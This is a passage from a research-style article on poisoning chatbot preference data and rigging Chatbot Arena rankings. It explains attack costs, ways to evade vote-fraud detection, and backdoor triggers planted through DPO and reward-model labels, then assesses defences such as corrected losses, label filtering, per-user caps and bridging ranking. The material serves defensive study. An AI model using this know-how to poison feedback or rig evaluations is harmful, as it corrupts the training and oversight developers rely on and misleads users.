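By late 2024, Arena used commercial bot detection, limited how many votes one internet address could cast per day, removed the most common duplicate prompts and compared each user's votes with past voting patterns. It also discarded votes if an answer revealed the model's name. Huang and colleagues worked with the team on further measures, including user login, and estimated the cost of an attack as

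⌈N/m⌉ · c_account + N · c_action + c_detector

Here N is the number of actions, m is the number of actions one account may take, and the three costs are for an account, an action and the software that recognises the model. The brackets round the number of accounts up to a whole number. Without safeguards, an attacker needs only one account and pays almost nothing per action, so the total is about $440, the cost of the software.

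If Arena ignored repeated prompts, the attacker would need a new prompt for each battle, and the researchers estimate that training the software on each one would cost $2.20. Moving a model from fifth to first over 206,000 battles would then cost about $453,000. The cost would be lower if the software also worked on prompts it had not been trained on, as the software built by Min and colleagues did. A company promoting its own model can also recognise that model's output more cheaply than an outsider can.

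To detect attackers, Huang and colleagues calculated how likely an honest user would be to cast the same series of votes, and flagged users for whom that probability was very low. This caught attackers who voted at random when the target model was absent, but not those who voted according to the public ranking in those battles. Arena could mislead the second group by publishing slightly altered scores. In simulations this made them detectable, but stronger alterations also made the published ranking less accurate.

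Min and colleagues got similar results. Suspending users after 100 identical votes in a row removed 80% of the gain from an attacker who kept abstaining. But when an attacker mixed in about 20% normal votes, detection fell to 20% while the attack lost less than 15% of its effect. Discarding votes that contradicted a strong favourite reduced the gain from about ten places to six or seven, but it would also have discarded honest votes from people who preferred the weaker model's answer.

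Fleisig and colleagues tried changing the ranking formula to give less weight to wins by weak models. With this change, the largest gain from adding copies fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose from 2.74 to 2.81. All of these measurements come from simulations. Arena does not appear to have published how many votes its safeguards reject on the live site or how many hostile votes they miss.

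### New models in 2026

Arena still invites people to vote as often as they like. Its April 2026 policy covers which models the platform lists and how often it shows them, but not vote fraud. A model needs at least 1,000 votes, and usually more, to enter the ranking.

Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of votes needed for an attack grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, which suggests that Arena's millions of votes offer considerable protection. But models with fewer votes are less protected. In the October table, the top model had only 4,892 votes, while an older rival had 84,095. The following simplified calculation shows how much a model's score rises if it has won half its battles and an attacker adds 50 wins against average opponents.

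| Votes the model already has | Gain from 50 rigged wins |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17 points |
| 4,892 | 3.5 points |
| 84,095 | 0.2 points |

An attack would therefore work best soon after a launch, when the model has few votes and Arena may be showing it more often. If a company tested the model on the site before release, Arena's policy offers some protection by marking its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Arena also reweights votes so that showing a model more often doesn't bias its score, but this doesn't remove dishonest votes.

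### From a rigged ranking to a changed model

The vote counts in these studies can't be converted into the number of ratings needed to poison a chatbot. A ranking has one score per model, and every vote affects those scores, whatever the prompt. A chatbot in training learns from the text being rated, so a vote's effect depends on which answer won, which other prompts resemble the one voted on and how the developer trains the chatbot. It could take far more votes to change a chatbot's general behaviour than to raise its rank, and far fewer to change its answer on a subject that almost nobody else asks about.

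Rigging the ranking is also poorly suited to most kinds of feedback poisoning, because the attacker votes for one model's answers whether they are true, false, careful or reckless. If a developer trained a chatbot on such votes, it might pick up the favoured model's tone and formatting, but the votes wouldn't specifically train it to repeat a false claim or respond to a secret trigger. In the largest attack in Huang and colleagues' table, votes for the target also made up only about 0.2% of the total.

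An attacker who wanted to influence training would vote on the content of the responses, regardless of which model wrote them. Arena lets them choose the prompt and the winner, which is the access the coin-flip attack requires. But they couldn't choose which two models answered, and they might never learn whether a developer had received the conversation or trained on it. No published study appears to have traced the effect of rigged Arena votes on a trained model.

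Rigged votes could also affect which models the public gets, if a developer uses Arena scores to decide what to release. Arena tells users that their feedback can influence "which models move forward", and Meta tested at least 27 private versions there in early 2025, according to The Decoder. Outsiders would struggle to promote one of these versions, because Arena lists unreleased models under code names and outsiders have no labelled answers to help them recognise these models. The developer's own staff could easily recognise them, but would gain little by misleading their employer about which version people prefer.

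## Correcting the training loss and filtering the data

A developer can limit the damage from bad ratings without knowing anything about the raters, either by changing the training loss so that a wrong label has less effect or by removing suspicious examples before training. Most research on these methods started from scattered, honest mistakes. An attacker's labels may be few, agree with one another and all concern a single subject, so a method that handles honest mistakes well can fail against them.

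A small hypothetical example is enough to test most of the methods. Ten honest users compare a true and a false answer to an obscure question, and eight choose the true one. An attacker then adds seven votes for the false answer, which now leads nine to eight. The dataset also contains millions of ratings on other subjects.

### Correcting for a known error rate

Suppose every label has the same chance e of being wrong. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, showed how to cancel the average effect of such errors. They compute the DPO loss twice for each pair, once with the label as given and once with it reversed, and combine the results:

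corrected loss = [(1 − e) · loss(label as given) − e · loss(label reversed)] / (1 − 2e)

To see why this works, let R be the ordinary loss under the right label and W the loss under the wrong one. With probability 1 − e the given label is right, and the corrected loss is [(1 − e)R − eW] / (1 − 2e). With probability e it is wrong, and R and W change places. The average is

{(1 − e)[(1 − e)R − eW] + e[(1 − e)W − eR]} / (1 − 2e)

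The two W terms cancel, leaving [(1 − e)² − e²]R / (1 − 2e). Since (1 − e)² − e² = 1 − 2e, the average equals R, the loss on clean labels.

An older remedy, label smoothing, uses a plus sign and no divisor:

smoothed loss = (1 − e) · loss(label as given) + e · loss(label reversed)

If e = 0.2 and the model already gives the better answer an 80% chance of winning, then R = −log 0.8 = 0.22 and W = −log 0.2 = 1.61.

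| Loss | Label right (80% of cases) | Label wrong (20% of cases) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.50 |
| Smoothed | 0.50 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Corrected | −0.24 | 2.07 | 0.22 |

Only the corrected loss equals, on average, the loss on clean labels. With many votes, if a share s of those recorded favours answer A, ordinary DPO fits s, smoothing fits (1 − e)s + e(1 − s), and the correction fits (s − e)/(1 − 2e). When honest users prefer A 80% of the time and a fifth of the labels are wrong (e = 0.2), A gets 68% of the recorded votes. Smoothing lowers this to 61%, and the correction restores it to 80%.

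With the correction, a developer needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels to reach the same accuracy, according to bounds derived by Chowdhury and colleagues. That is 2.8 times as many labels at e = 0.2 and 25 times as many at e = 0.4.

In their main experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues had GPT‑2 Large continue film reviews and treated a sentiment classifier's score as the true reward, with positive reviews scoring close to 1. They flipped 40% of the labels at random. After 1,000 training steps, ordinary DPO scored 0.88, smoothing 0.83 and the corrected loss 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. When they instead trained a separate reward model and then used PPO, the correction raised the score from 0.78 to 0.94, while smoothing raised it to 0.87.

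These flips were random, as the derivation requires. It assumes that every pair has the same chance of error, whatever the subject, that this chance is below one half, and that the developer knows it. In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing e by cross-validation, which estimates the noise in the whole dataset. A few hundred hostile labels among a million would hardly affect that estimate.

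A better estimate would not help with the obscure question either. Both formulas give more than one half exactly when s is more than one half, so neither the correction nor smoothing can change which answer leads. The false answer leads by nine votes to eight, and the correction slightly widens that lead.

The correction is worse still for prompts that only the attacker rates, such as those containing a secret trigger. DPO scales each pair's gradient by a factor that starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the model comes to agree with the label. The correction adds e/(1 − 2e) to that factor, or one third at e = 0.2. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that this makes a wrong label move the model faster in the wrong direction, and they rely on correct labels to outweigh it. Prompts that only the attacker rates have no other labels to outweigh the attacker's, and at e = 0.2 the factor never drops below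 one third.

Smoothing instead subtracts e from the factor, so training stops once the Bradley-Terry probability that the attacker's answer is preferred reaches 80%. This gives little protection because DPO multiplies the change in log-odds between the two answers by β before computing that probability. With β = 0.1, the model can raise the odds of the attacker's answer over the other one by a factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million, before training stops.

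Chowdhury and colleagues call smoothing biased, whereas *PORT* (2026) credits it with provable robustness when the noise rate is bounded. The two views can be reconciled if "robust" means only that random errors leave the better answer ahead. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends values of e from 0.05 to 0.2 for human annotation, but the crowdworkers' disagreement rates cited earlier, 19% to 37%, would call for higher values.

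Newer variants of DPO mostly adjust how much each pair counts. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) compares two of them on a public-health task in which a model turns instructions about priorities into scoring formulas. Dr. DPO, which gives less weight to pairs that look corrupted, beat ordinary DPO by 2% to 5% at every noise level. DPO‑PRO, the method the paper proposes, scored below ordinary DPO at a noise level of 0.3 and up to 25% above it at 0.6. Its most cautious setting lost 11% when there was no noise. If only a few labels are bad, a setting this cautious could therefore reduce performance more than the bad labels would.

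### Giving each label its own error term

Instead of one error rate for the whole dataset, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give each comparison a separate error term δ:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b) + δ)

If an annotator has picked a much worse answer, a large δ can account for that choice, and the reward model need not change its scores to fit it. Left free, the error terms would account for every label and the reward model would learn nothing. Bukharin and colleagues therefore add a penalty of λ · |δ| to the loss, with λ between 0 and 1. If m is the current gap r(a) − r(b), the best value is

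δ = max{log(1/λ − 1) − m, 0}

An ordinary label pushes the gap up in proportion to 1 − σ(m). Wherever δ is above zero, the push becomes 1 − σ(m + δ), which equals λ, so no label can push harder than λ. At λ = 0.3, a label that contradicts the reward model by 2 units pushes with a force of 0.3 instead of 0.88, while one that agrees with it by 2 units still pushes with a force of 0.12. The method also works with DPO, where contradictory labels would otherwise have the most influence.

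This cap helps while most labels on a subject are honest. When most are false, it helps the attacker, because the honest labels become the outliers whose influence it limits. In the nine-to-eight case, the eight honest labels can push with a combined force of at most 8 × 0.3 = 2.4. The nine false labels balance this at 0.27 each, when the reward model gives the false answer a 73% chance of winning. Ordinary training would have stopped at 53%.

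Bukharin and colleagues prove that their reward estimate can be about as accurate as one from clean data, provided the wrong labels are sparse and do not greatly outnumber the distinct prompt-and-answer combinations. The errors need not be random, so the result appears to cover deliberate attacks. But accuracy here is an average over all the training comparisons. Errors on 17 comparisons in a million barely change that average, even if those 17 are the attacker's whole target.

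Another difficulty is that the theorem sets λ to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons, in a formula that also divides the main loss by n. At that setting, raising δ always increases the penalty by more than it reduces the main loss, so every error term stays at zero and the method reduces to ordinary reward training with bounded scores. The case for the error terms therefore depends on the experiments.

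Those experiments suggest that the method can help with ordinary human error. Bukharin and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on public preference data without adding false labels, and had Claude 3 Sonnet compare the trained models' answers with those of the starting model, which had already been fine-tuned on example answers. Adding error terms to DPO raised its win rate from 59.9% to 64.1% on dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% on summaries. The method flagged 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels as outliers, and Claude agreed with the flagged labels less often than with the rest. When the researchers did add false labels to these datasets, they chose which labels to flip at random.

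In a test closer to an attack, the researchers trained simulated robots after reversing the labels on the pairs where the better choice was clearest. With 6.25% of labels reversed, the error terms improved two of the three robots and made the third slightly worse. With 25% reversed, robots trained with error terms earned only 16% to 26% of the reward they could earn with a correct reward function, compared with 8% to 21% without error terms. Even these wrong labels were spread across the whole task rather than concentrated in one part of it.

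### Guarantees when part of the data can be anything

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, consider a stronger attacker who reads the whole dataset and then changes up to a fraction ε of the comparisons in any way, including the answers themselves. The developer knows ε but not which comparisons the attacker changed.

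Their method fits a reward model, drops the fraction ε of comparisons that fit it worst, refits the model to the rest, and repeats until the fit hardly improves. It also screens the answers for signs of tampering. When the data cover some subjects poorly, the developer keeps a range of plausible reward models and chooses a policy (a way of answering) that does well even under the less favourable ones.

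The guarantee limits how much reward the final policy loses compared with the best one. If the data cover every subject well, this limit is roughly proportional to ε. Under weaker assumptions about coverage, it grows with √ε or, for small ε, with ε^(1/4). For ε = 0.01%, the three expressions equal 0.01%, 1% and 10%, before multiplication by constants that grow with the number of features used to describe an answer.

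Dropping the worst-fitting comparisons has the same weakness as the error terms. If a question has nine false votes and eight honest ones, the procedure gets a better fit by dropping the eight honest ones. The table shows the share of support that each method would assign to the true answer if the question shared nothing with the rest of the data. It uses e = 0.2 and λ = 0.3, and assumes that the developer's allowance is large enough to drop every vote for the trailing answer.

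| Method | Before the attack (8 votes to 2) | After the attack (8 votes to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 80% | 47% |
| Label smoothing | 68% | 48% |
| Corrected loss | 100% | 45% |
| Error term for each label | 93% | 27% |
| Dropping the worst-fitting labels | 100% | 0% |

The methods that correct honest mistakes most strongly also help the attacker most once the false answer leads. However, they make the attack harder to complete. With three hostile votes instead of seven, the error terms would still give the true answer 81%, compared with 62% under ordinary DPO.

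The coverage assumption in the theorem behind the strongest guarantee excludes this situation. Mandal and colleagues describe each answer by a vector of numerical features, assume that its reward is a weighted sum of them, and require the comparisons to vary in every direction of that feature space by at least five times ε. If a subject has its own feature and the vectors are scaled to length 1 at most, the subject must make up at least 1.25 times ε of the data. A developer who allowed for 1% corruption would therefore need every subject to supply at least 1.25% of the comparisons, which recipes might do on a popular chatbot but an invented animal would not.

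Mandal and colleagues tested their method only in a simulated grid world, and describe applying it to language models as interesting but challenging.

### Removing the pairs that could do most harm

In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) present what they believe is the first DPO defence designed specifically against attackers who choose which labels to reverse. It applies to a simplified model in which the score of an answer is a weighted sum of fixed features. If v is the difference between the features of the two answers in a pair, the gradient is −β(1 − σ(z))v for the original label and βσ(z)v for the reversed one, where z is the model's current preference for the answer originally marked better. Subtracting the first from the second leaves βv. Reversing a label therefore changes the gradient by an amount that doesn't depend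 on the state of the model, and the developer can calculate it before training starts.

If an attacker can reverse at most K labels, the developer removes the K pairs that could do the most damage, whether or not anyone has tampered with them. A softer version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight. Reversing a pair's label doesn't change the length of v, so an attacker can't use it to hide the pair from this rule.

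Yang and colleagues tested this on 160,000 pairs from a dataset based on Reddit votes, with 30% of the labels reversed. They measured how far the resulting model's choices among 100 candidate answers diverged from those of a model trained on clean labels. When the attacker reversed the labels of the highest-impact pairs, removing those pairs cut the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. Removal helped much less when the attacker instead chose labels that would move the model towards a particular target. Combining removal with a penalty for straying from the starting model gave a divergence of 0.118, which was 9.3% lower than the 0.130 from the penalty alone.

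The 9.3% figure is more relevant to feedback poisoning, and the attacker in that test had reversed 48,000 labels. Across three datasets, the versions with a penalty beat ordinary DPO when attackers had reversed 20% to 30% of the labels. With smaller attacks, the loss of good data and the bias from the penalty could do more harm than the attack itself.

The rule may miss a small attack on one subject. If K is 7, the developer removes the seven most consequential pairs in the entire dataset, which may have nothing to do with the attacker's question. Two answers that differ in one detail have similar features, so their pair ranks low. The insecure code from the coin-flip experiments would probably stay in the data, because only one short setting separates the safe program from the unsafe one. The guarantees don't extend to full language models, although Yang and colleagues report preliminary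 tests on small networks.

### Looking for poisoned pairs

A filter can only work if poisoned examples differ detectably from honest ones. In the attacks on DPO by Pathmanathan and colleagues, they differ little, because both answers come from the original data and the attacks only add a trigger and reverse the preference. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, simple anomaly detection failed to stop these attacks.

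Baumgärtner and colleagues also consider detection ineffective against their planted mentions of companies and groups. The answers rewritten to include these mentions closely resembled the originals in wording and meaning. Testing the trained reward model on ordinary comparisons would not have revealed the attack either. Its accuracy was 71.8% with or without poisoned data on one dataset, and 72.7% with it and 72.6% without it on the other.

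Another approach filters examples by whether a trained model agrees with their labels, regardless of how the examples look. Bukharin and colleagues included such a filter in their comparison. They trained a model with DPO on all the data, discarded pairs in which it did not favour the preferred answer by a set margin, and trained again, which doubled the training computation. On summaries, the filter raised the win rate from 57.7% to 62.6%, slightly higher than with the error terms, but on dialogue it lowered the win rate from 59.9% to 55.1%. The error terms had flagged few labels in the dialogue data, so the filter may have removed more useful pairs than wrong ones.

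This filter would catch a lone false label among many honest ones on the same question. It would be less effective against a group of consistent false labels, because the first model learns from the poisoned pairs too. The reward models that Rando and Tramèr poisoned with a secret word preferred harmful answers whenever the word appeared, so a filter based on such a model would keep the attacker's labels. Pathmanathan and colleagues mention a method from earlier research that compares each label with those on the most similar examples. It has the same problem if those examples also came from the attacker.

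Cross-validation, which checks each example with a model that did not train on it, helps only if all the attacker's examples are left out of training together. If the data is split randomly into ten parts, about nine tenths of the attacker's examples remain in training when the filter checks the rest. A developer could instead split the data by subject and, for example, check the labels on interest rates with a model trained on everything else. What that model learned from other data might be enough to detect an implausible claim, but it would not help with claims about an obscure animal or small company. There seems to be no published test of this approach against feedback poisoning.

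Limiting how far training moves the model reduces the damage without identifying any bad pairs. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that their backdoor grew weaker when they raised β, which keeps the tuned model closer to its starting point, and when they made fewer passes through the data. Gao and colleagues had found that a larger β gave no protection against random errors. The results may differ because a backdoor moves the model a long way on a few prompts, and a larger β limits that movement. A larger β also limits what the model can learn from honest ratings.

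### Keeping the reward model's data separate

Baumgärtner and colleagues had poisoned both the chatbot's fine-tuning data and the reward model's training data. To test an attack that reached only the chatbot, they had a clean reward model pick the best answers their poisoned chatbots had written.

In the early rounds, the clean reward model picked few answers with the planted mention, although the chatbot had written some and the poisoned reward model favoured them. It picked them often only when most of the chatbot's answers contained the mention. Baumgärtner and colleagues therefore recommend a trusted source for the reward model's data, or at least different sources for the two stages. They did not retrain a chatbot on the clean model's choices, so they haven't shown how it would behave.

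A trusted reward model may still give the attacker's answers high scores for other reasons. On Anthropic's data, the clean reward model scored the planted answer above the original good one in 22% of cases. On the Reddit data it did so in 65%, perhaps because a language model had polished the planted answers, while Reddit users had written the originals.

Unlike the statistical methods, separation keeps user ratings out of the reward model entirely, so a small, consistent attack on one subject doesn't defeat it, no matter how many ratings agree or how obscure the subject is. For a chatbot, this would mean training the reward model on paid labels and taking only prompts from users. The loss in accuracy could be small, since adding public ratings to paid ones raised the accuracy of BlenderBot 3's reward model by only 0.4 percentage points. But the developer would lose information about subjects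 the paid annotators don't cover, which are also the subjects where users' ratings are easiest to poison.

The approach still has limits. DPO and KTO have no separate reward model to protect, so a developer who uses either to train on user ratings would have to switch to another method. Dishonest annotators could still corrupt the trusted labels. The attack by Chen and colleagues used only prompts and worked by finding text that the reward model already misjudged.

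### Discarding ratings on prompts that dictate the answer

A more specific filter could catch the coin-flip attack. The attack's prompt contains both of the sentences the model may give, so a developer could use a simple text comparison to discard any rating where the answer appears almost word for word in the prompt. This would work regardless of how many such ratings there were or whether honest users had rated the same subject.

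Filtering out answers that repeat much of the prompt would also remove some honest ratings, such as those given when people ask a chatbot to choose between two titles, answer a multiple-choice question or correct one word in a paragraph. A developer could keep these ratings for judging how well the model follows instructions and exclude them from training on facts, but would need a reliable way to tell the two purposes apart.

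An attacker who noticed the filter would stop quoting the sentences. They could paraphrase or translate the false claim, or introduce it several messages earlier if the filter read only the latest message. They could also ask the model to invent an encyclopedia entry about an African animal called a wag, then upvote the versions they liked.

To catch these, the developer could measure how much the prompt raised the probability of the answer. If the model gives the false sentence once in a million times when asked the plain question and 43% of the time after the attacker's prompt, the prompt made it 430,000 times as likely. But a request to summarise a report raises the probability of an accurate summary by far more than that, since the model could hardly have written it without the report. A strict threshold would therefore discard most ratings of answers about documents, code and other pasted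 text.

Even an imperfect filter would slow the attack. If indirect wording reduced the chance of the false answer from 43% to 5%, the attacker would need about five times as many prompts, by the p(1 − p) rule from the coin-flip attack. The model would also phrase the claim differently each time, so the upvotes would no longer all reinforce one sentence. That could weaken the attack, or it could teach the model a more general form of the claim that carries over better to ordinary questions. The published experiments used fixed sentences, so they don't show which effect would be larger.

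## Limiting how much any one user can change the result

Loss corrections and data filters fail on obscure questions partly because they ignore who gave each label. If a provider knows which account gave each rating, it can limit how much any one account contributes. Unlike Meta's troll detection for BlenderBot 3, this doesn't require deciding who is honest.

Suppose ten users score an answer from 0 to 10. Eight are honest and give 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8, 9 and 9, which average 8. The other two are attackers and give 0. In a worse case, each attacker has the chatbot repeat the answer and scores it six times, so there are 12 hostile ratings and 8 honest ones.

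| Method | Attackers rate once each | Attackers rate six times each |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all ratings | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| Median of all ratings | 8 | 0 |
| Mean, one vote per user | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Median, one vote per user | 8 | 8 |

The median is the middle score in sorted order, so the number of zeros affects it but their distance from the other scores doesn't. Limiting each user to one vote removes the extra ratings, but the attackers still lower the mean by 1.6 points.

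The median works less well when honest users disagree. If four give 2 and four give 9, the two attackers can bring the median to 2 by scoring 0 or to 9 by scoring 10. Whatever they score, the mean stays between 4.4 and 6.4.

A developer who trains on individual ratings can apply a cap through weights. If a user has given m ratings, each one gets the weight

w = min(1, c/m)

so the user's total weight never exceeds c. With c = 5, the 200 hostile ratings in the main coin-flip experiment would count as 5 if they all came from one account, and the attacker would need 40 accounts to restore their full weight. The cap also applies to a conscientious user who rates hundreds of answers with care.

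### Raters who gain by exaggerating

Raters whose influence is capped can still misreport what they like. A method is strategyproof if no rater can get a result they like better by misreporting, whatever the other raters do. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) showed that existing methods of training on diverse raters' preferences are not strategyproof.

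They describe each answer with a list of numerical features φ and each rater with a list of weights θ, so that rater i's reward from answer y to prompt x is θᵢ · φ(x, y). The developer wants to maximise the average reward across all k raters.

Suppose one rater cares only about brevity and another only about politeness. Answer A scores ½ on both features, while answer B scores ¾ on brevity and 0 on politeness. If both raters are truthful, A has a total reward of 1 and B has ¾, so training favours A and the first rater gets ½. Now suppose the first rater pretends to dislike politeness as much as they like brevity. A's reported total falls to ½ while B's stays at ¾, so training favours B. The first rater's true reward rises from ½ to ¾, and the second rater's falls from ½ to 0.

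MaxMin-RLHF, a method that maximises the reward of the worst-off rater, can also be manipulated. If the second rater values both features equally, the same lie makes the first rater appear worst off under A, so the method switches to B.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also construct a case where one strategic rater destroys nearly all the value for everyone else. This rater slightly prefers answer B but claims an extreme preference for a feature of B that nobody cares about. The case is unusual because the other raters' preferences are so mild that their sum only equals the strongest preference a single rater may claim.

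With k raters, any fully strategyproof method achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average reward. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which the only strategyproof voting rule is to let one fixed voter decide, provided at least three options can win and chance plays no part. Suppose there are 100 raters, and the deciding rater's favourite answer is worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others. A second answer is worth nearly 1 to that rater and 1 to each of the others. The rule picks the favourite, for a total reward of about 1 instead of nearly 100. Choosing the deciding rater at random doesn't help if all the raters have different favourites and share a second choice.

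### Taking the median of raters' preferences

To avoid this price, Kleine Buening and colleagues add an assumption and settle for a method that is approximately strategyproof, which they call Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a rater's observed choices most probable. The method calculates one for each rater and surrounds it with a set Cᵢ of other weights that fit the data nearly as well. It then takes the median of each weight across raters and chooses the policy π that maximises

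min over θ in C of the average of θ · φ(x, y)

where C contains every median(θ₁, …, θₖ) that can be formed by taking one θᵢ from each Cᵢ. The minimum makes the method pessimistic, because it judges each policy by the least favourable of these medians.

Suppose five raters give humour the weights −3, −1, 1, 2 and 4. The median is 1, so the model makes jokes. The rater at −3 can't change this by claiming −300, and claiming to like humour would only raise the median. The rater at 4 already has what they want. If the developer knew everyone's reported weights exactly, no rater could gain by lying. Because the developer has to estimate them, a small incentive remains. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the two guarantees are:

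gain from misreporting ≤ κᵢ · √(d/n)

loss in average reward ≤ √(d/k) + κ* · k · √(d/n)

Here d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per rater, and κᵢ and κ* are larger when the comparisons cover the possible answers poorly. With 10 features and 1,000 raters, the first term of the loss is 0.1. If κ* is 1, the second term falls to 0.1 only when each rater has made a billion comparisons. These are upper bounds, so the method might work with far less data, but the proofs don't show that it works with as few ratings as a typical chatbot user gives.

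The added assumption is that the model can raise or lower each feature independently. This rules out trade-offs like the one between brevity and politeness in the earlier example. The first term of the loss also relies on the median preference approaching the mean as the number of raters grows, which may not happen when preferences are lopsided. If 60 of 100 raters give humour a weight of +1 and 40 give it −5, the median is +1 but the mean is −1.4. The model would make jokes even though this lowers the average reward.

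Strategyproofness also doesn't address feedback poisoning, because an attacker who upvotes a false claim they want a chatbot to repeat is reporting their preference truthfully. The median still helps against this attacker, since one account can't move it far when most of the others agree.

### Bounded influence when few people rate each answer

If an attacker is the only person to score an answer, they determine both its mean and its median. In *Robust Sparse Voting*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) designed a method for such cases, where there are far more items than anyone can score. They require that removing any one voter change each item's score by at most L, a number the developer chooses, and they call this property L-Lipschitz resilience. F malicious voters can therefore move a score by at most F · L, even if nobody else has voted on the item.

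Their basic tool is the quadratically regularised median, the value of z that minimises

z²/(2L) + Σ |z − θₙ|

where θₙ is voter n's score and 0 is the neutral score. Each voter pulls z towards their own score with a force of 1, however far away it is, and the squared term pulls z back towards 0 with a force of z/L. A single voter can therefore hold the result at most L away from neutral. The table uses a scale from −5 to 5 and L = 0.5.

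| Votes on the answer | Mean | Median | Regularised median |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attacker gives 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Three attackers give 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.5 |
| One honest user gives 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Ten honest users give 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Ten honest users give 3, two attackers give −5 | 1.7 | 3 | 3 |

The third row shows the drawback of this protection. The formula can't distinguish a lone honest user from a lone attacker, so it discounts both.

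Allouah and colleagues also wanted their method to give the ordinary mean once enough people have voted. They clip each score to within L · N/4 of a regularised median, where N is the number of voters, and average the clipped scores. The allowed range widens as votes arrive, so on the same scale with L = 0.5, clipping has no effect from 80 voters onward, when a single vote can barely move the mean.

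Voters also use rating scales differently. If a voter scores only excellent answers, stretching their scores to run from 0 to 1 gives the worst of those answers a 0. The full algorithm, Mehestan, avoids this by comparing pairs of voters on items both have scored. It estimates how much to stretch and shift each voter's scores, limits every voter's influence on those estimates, and combines the adjusted scores with the regularised median.

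A smaller L gives stronger protection but requires more voters. In theory, if everyone has the same underlying preferences, Mehestan recovers them when the number of voters per item exceeds

(8/L) · (largest gap between true scores / smallest gap)²

With L = 0.1 and a largest gap ten times the smallest, that is 8,000 voters per item, though fewer may also be enough. In a simulation with 150 voters and 300 items, setting L to 0.1 made Mehestan much more resistant to malicious voters and only slightly less accurate when there were none. But a simpler method did better when votes were extremely sparse, because few voters had scored the same items, and chatbot ratings are probably even sparser.

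The limit also applies to each item separately. An attacker who rates the same false claim in answers to 200 slightly different prompts can move each score by L, and a model trained on the scores could learn from them all. A developer would therefore also need to limit each user's total weight in training.

### Agreement between users who usually disagree

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, lets users write short notes that add context to misleading posts. Other users rate whether a note is helpful. X doesn't publish a note just because most raters like it, but looks for approval from people who usually disagree, an approach known as bridging-based ranking. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, introduced the formula, which predicts user u's rating of note n as

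r̂ = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

A rating of 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful. μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is the user's own leniency. The viewpoints of the user and the note are f_u and f_n, and their product is positive when the two match. The remaining term, i_n, is approval that viewpoint doesn't explain, and X uses it as the note's score. The computer estimates all these numbers from the ratings alone by minimising the sum, over all ratings, of

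(r − r̂)² + λ_i · (i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + λ_f · (f_u² + f_n²)

Wojcik and colleagues set λ_i to 0.15 and λ_f to 0.03, so large values of i_n are penalized five times as heavily as large values of f_n. As a result, the model attributes approval to shared viewpoint as far as the ratings allow. A note needs a score of at least 0.40 to be shown to the public.

In the simplified example below, users on side A have a viewpoint of +1, users on side B have −1, and μ + i_u is 0.5 for everyone.

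| 100 ratings | Share helpful | Note's score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 from side A, all helpful | 100% | 0.08 |
| 90 from side A, helpful; 10 from side B, not helpful | 90% | 0.02 |
| 50 from each side, 45 of them helpful | 90% | 0.35 |
| 50 from each side, all helpful | 100% | 0.43 |

All four notes would have passed Twitter's earlier rule, which required 84% of ratings to be helpful. Only the last passes the bridging rule.

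The rule is similarly strict in practice. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that in data to January 2025, 59.7% of 126.9 million ratings were "helpful", but only 7.9% of notes had earned helpful status. X still describes each person's viewpoint with a single number (*Two Fault Lines*, 2026).

Wojcik and colleagues tested the method on Twitter users in December 2021. Notes selected by the bridging method made people 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post, compared with 22% for notes selected by the 84% rule. The team used this survey to choose its algorithm, so it probably overstates the chosen algorithm's effect. In a later survey with different notes, the reduction was 26%.

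After adjusting for viewpoint and leniency, the formula gives all raters equal influence on a note's score. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) replaces i_n with ρ_u · i_n, where ρ_u is larger for users whose past ratings followed the estimated quality of notes. On widely rated notes, this version needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy. It also reduced the effect of simulated coordinated attacks.

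A bridging rule could stop one political camp from training a chatbot to repeat the camp's slogans. It would do less to prevent general flattery, which can please both camps, or false claims about an invented animal, which have no political side.

### Community ratings in the training of language models

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting language models write notes alongside people, while human raters continue to decide which notes to show. Developers would then train the models on those ratings, which the paper calls reinforcement learning from community feedback. A model would earn a reward only if it satisfied people with different views. The paper also outlines the research such a system would need.

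*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the same name for a different method, which trains a model on pairwise preferences derived from citations. The citations serve as a measure of what the scientific community values.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training on ordinary users' reactions, using a reward model built from a million examples, each labelled by whether a user had given the response a "Love" reaction. The developers applied no major filtering and deliberately kept adversarial examples to avoid unexpected biases. Some protection came from two other reward models, one trained on experts' judgements of helpfulness and one designed to penalise harmful answers.

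As of October 2026, no major provider appears to have published results from a chatbot trained with a strategyproof median or a bridging rule.

### Fake accounts

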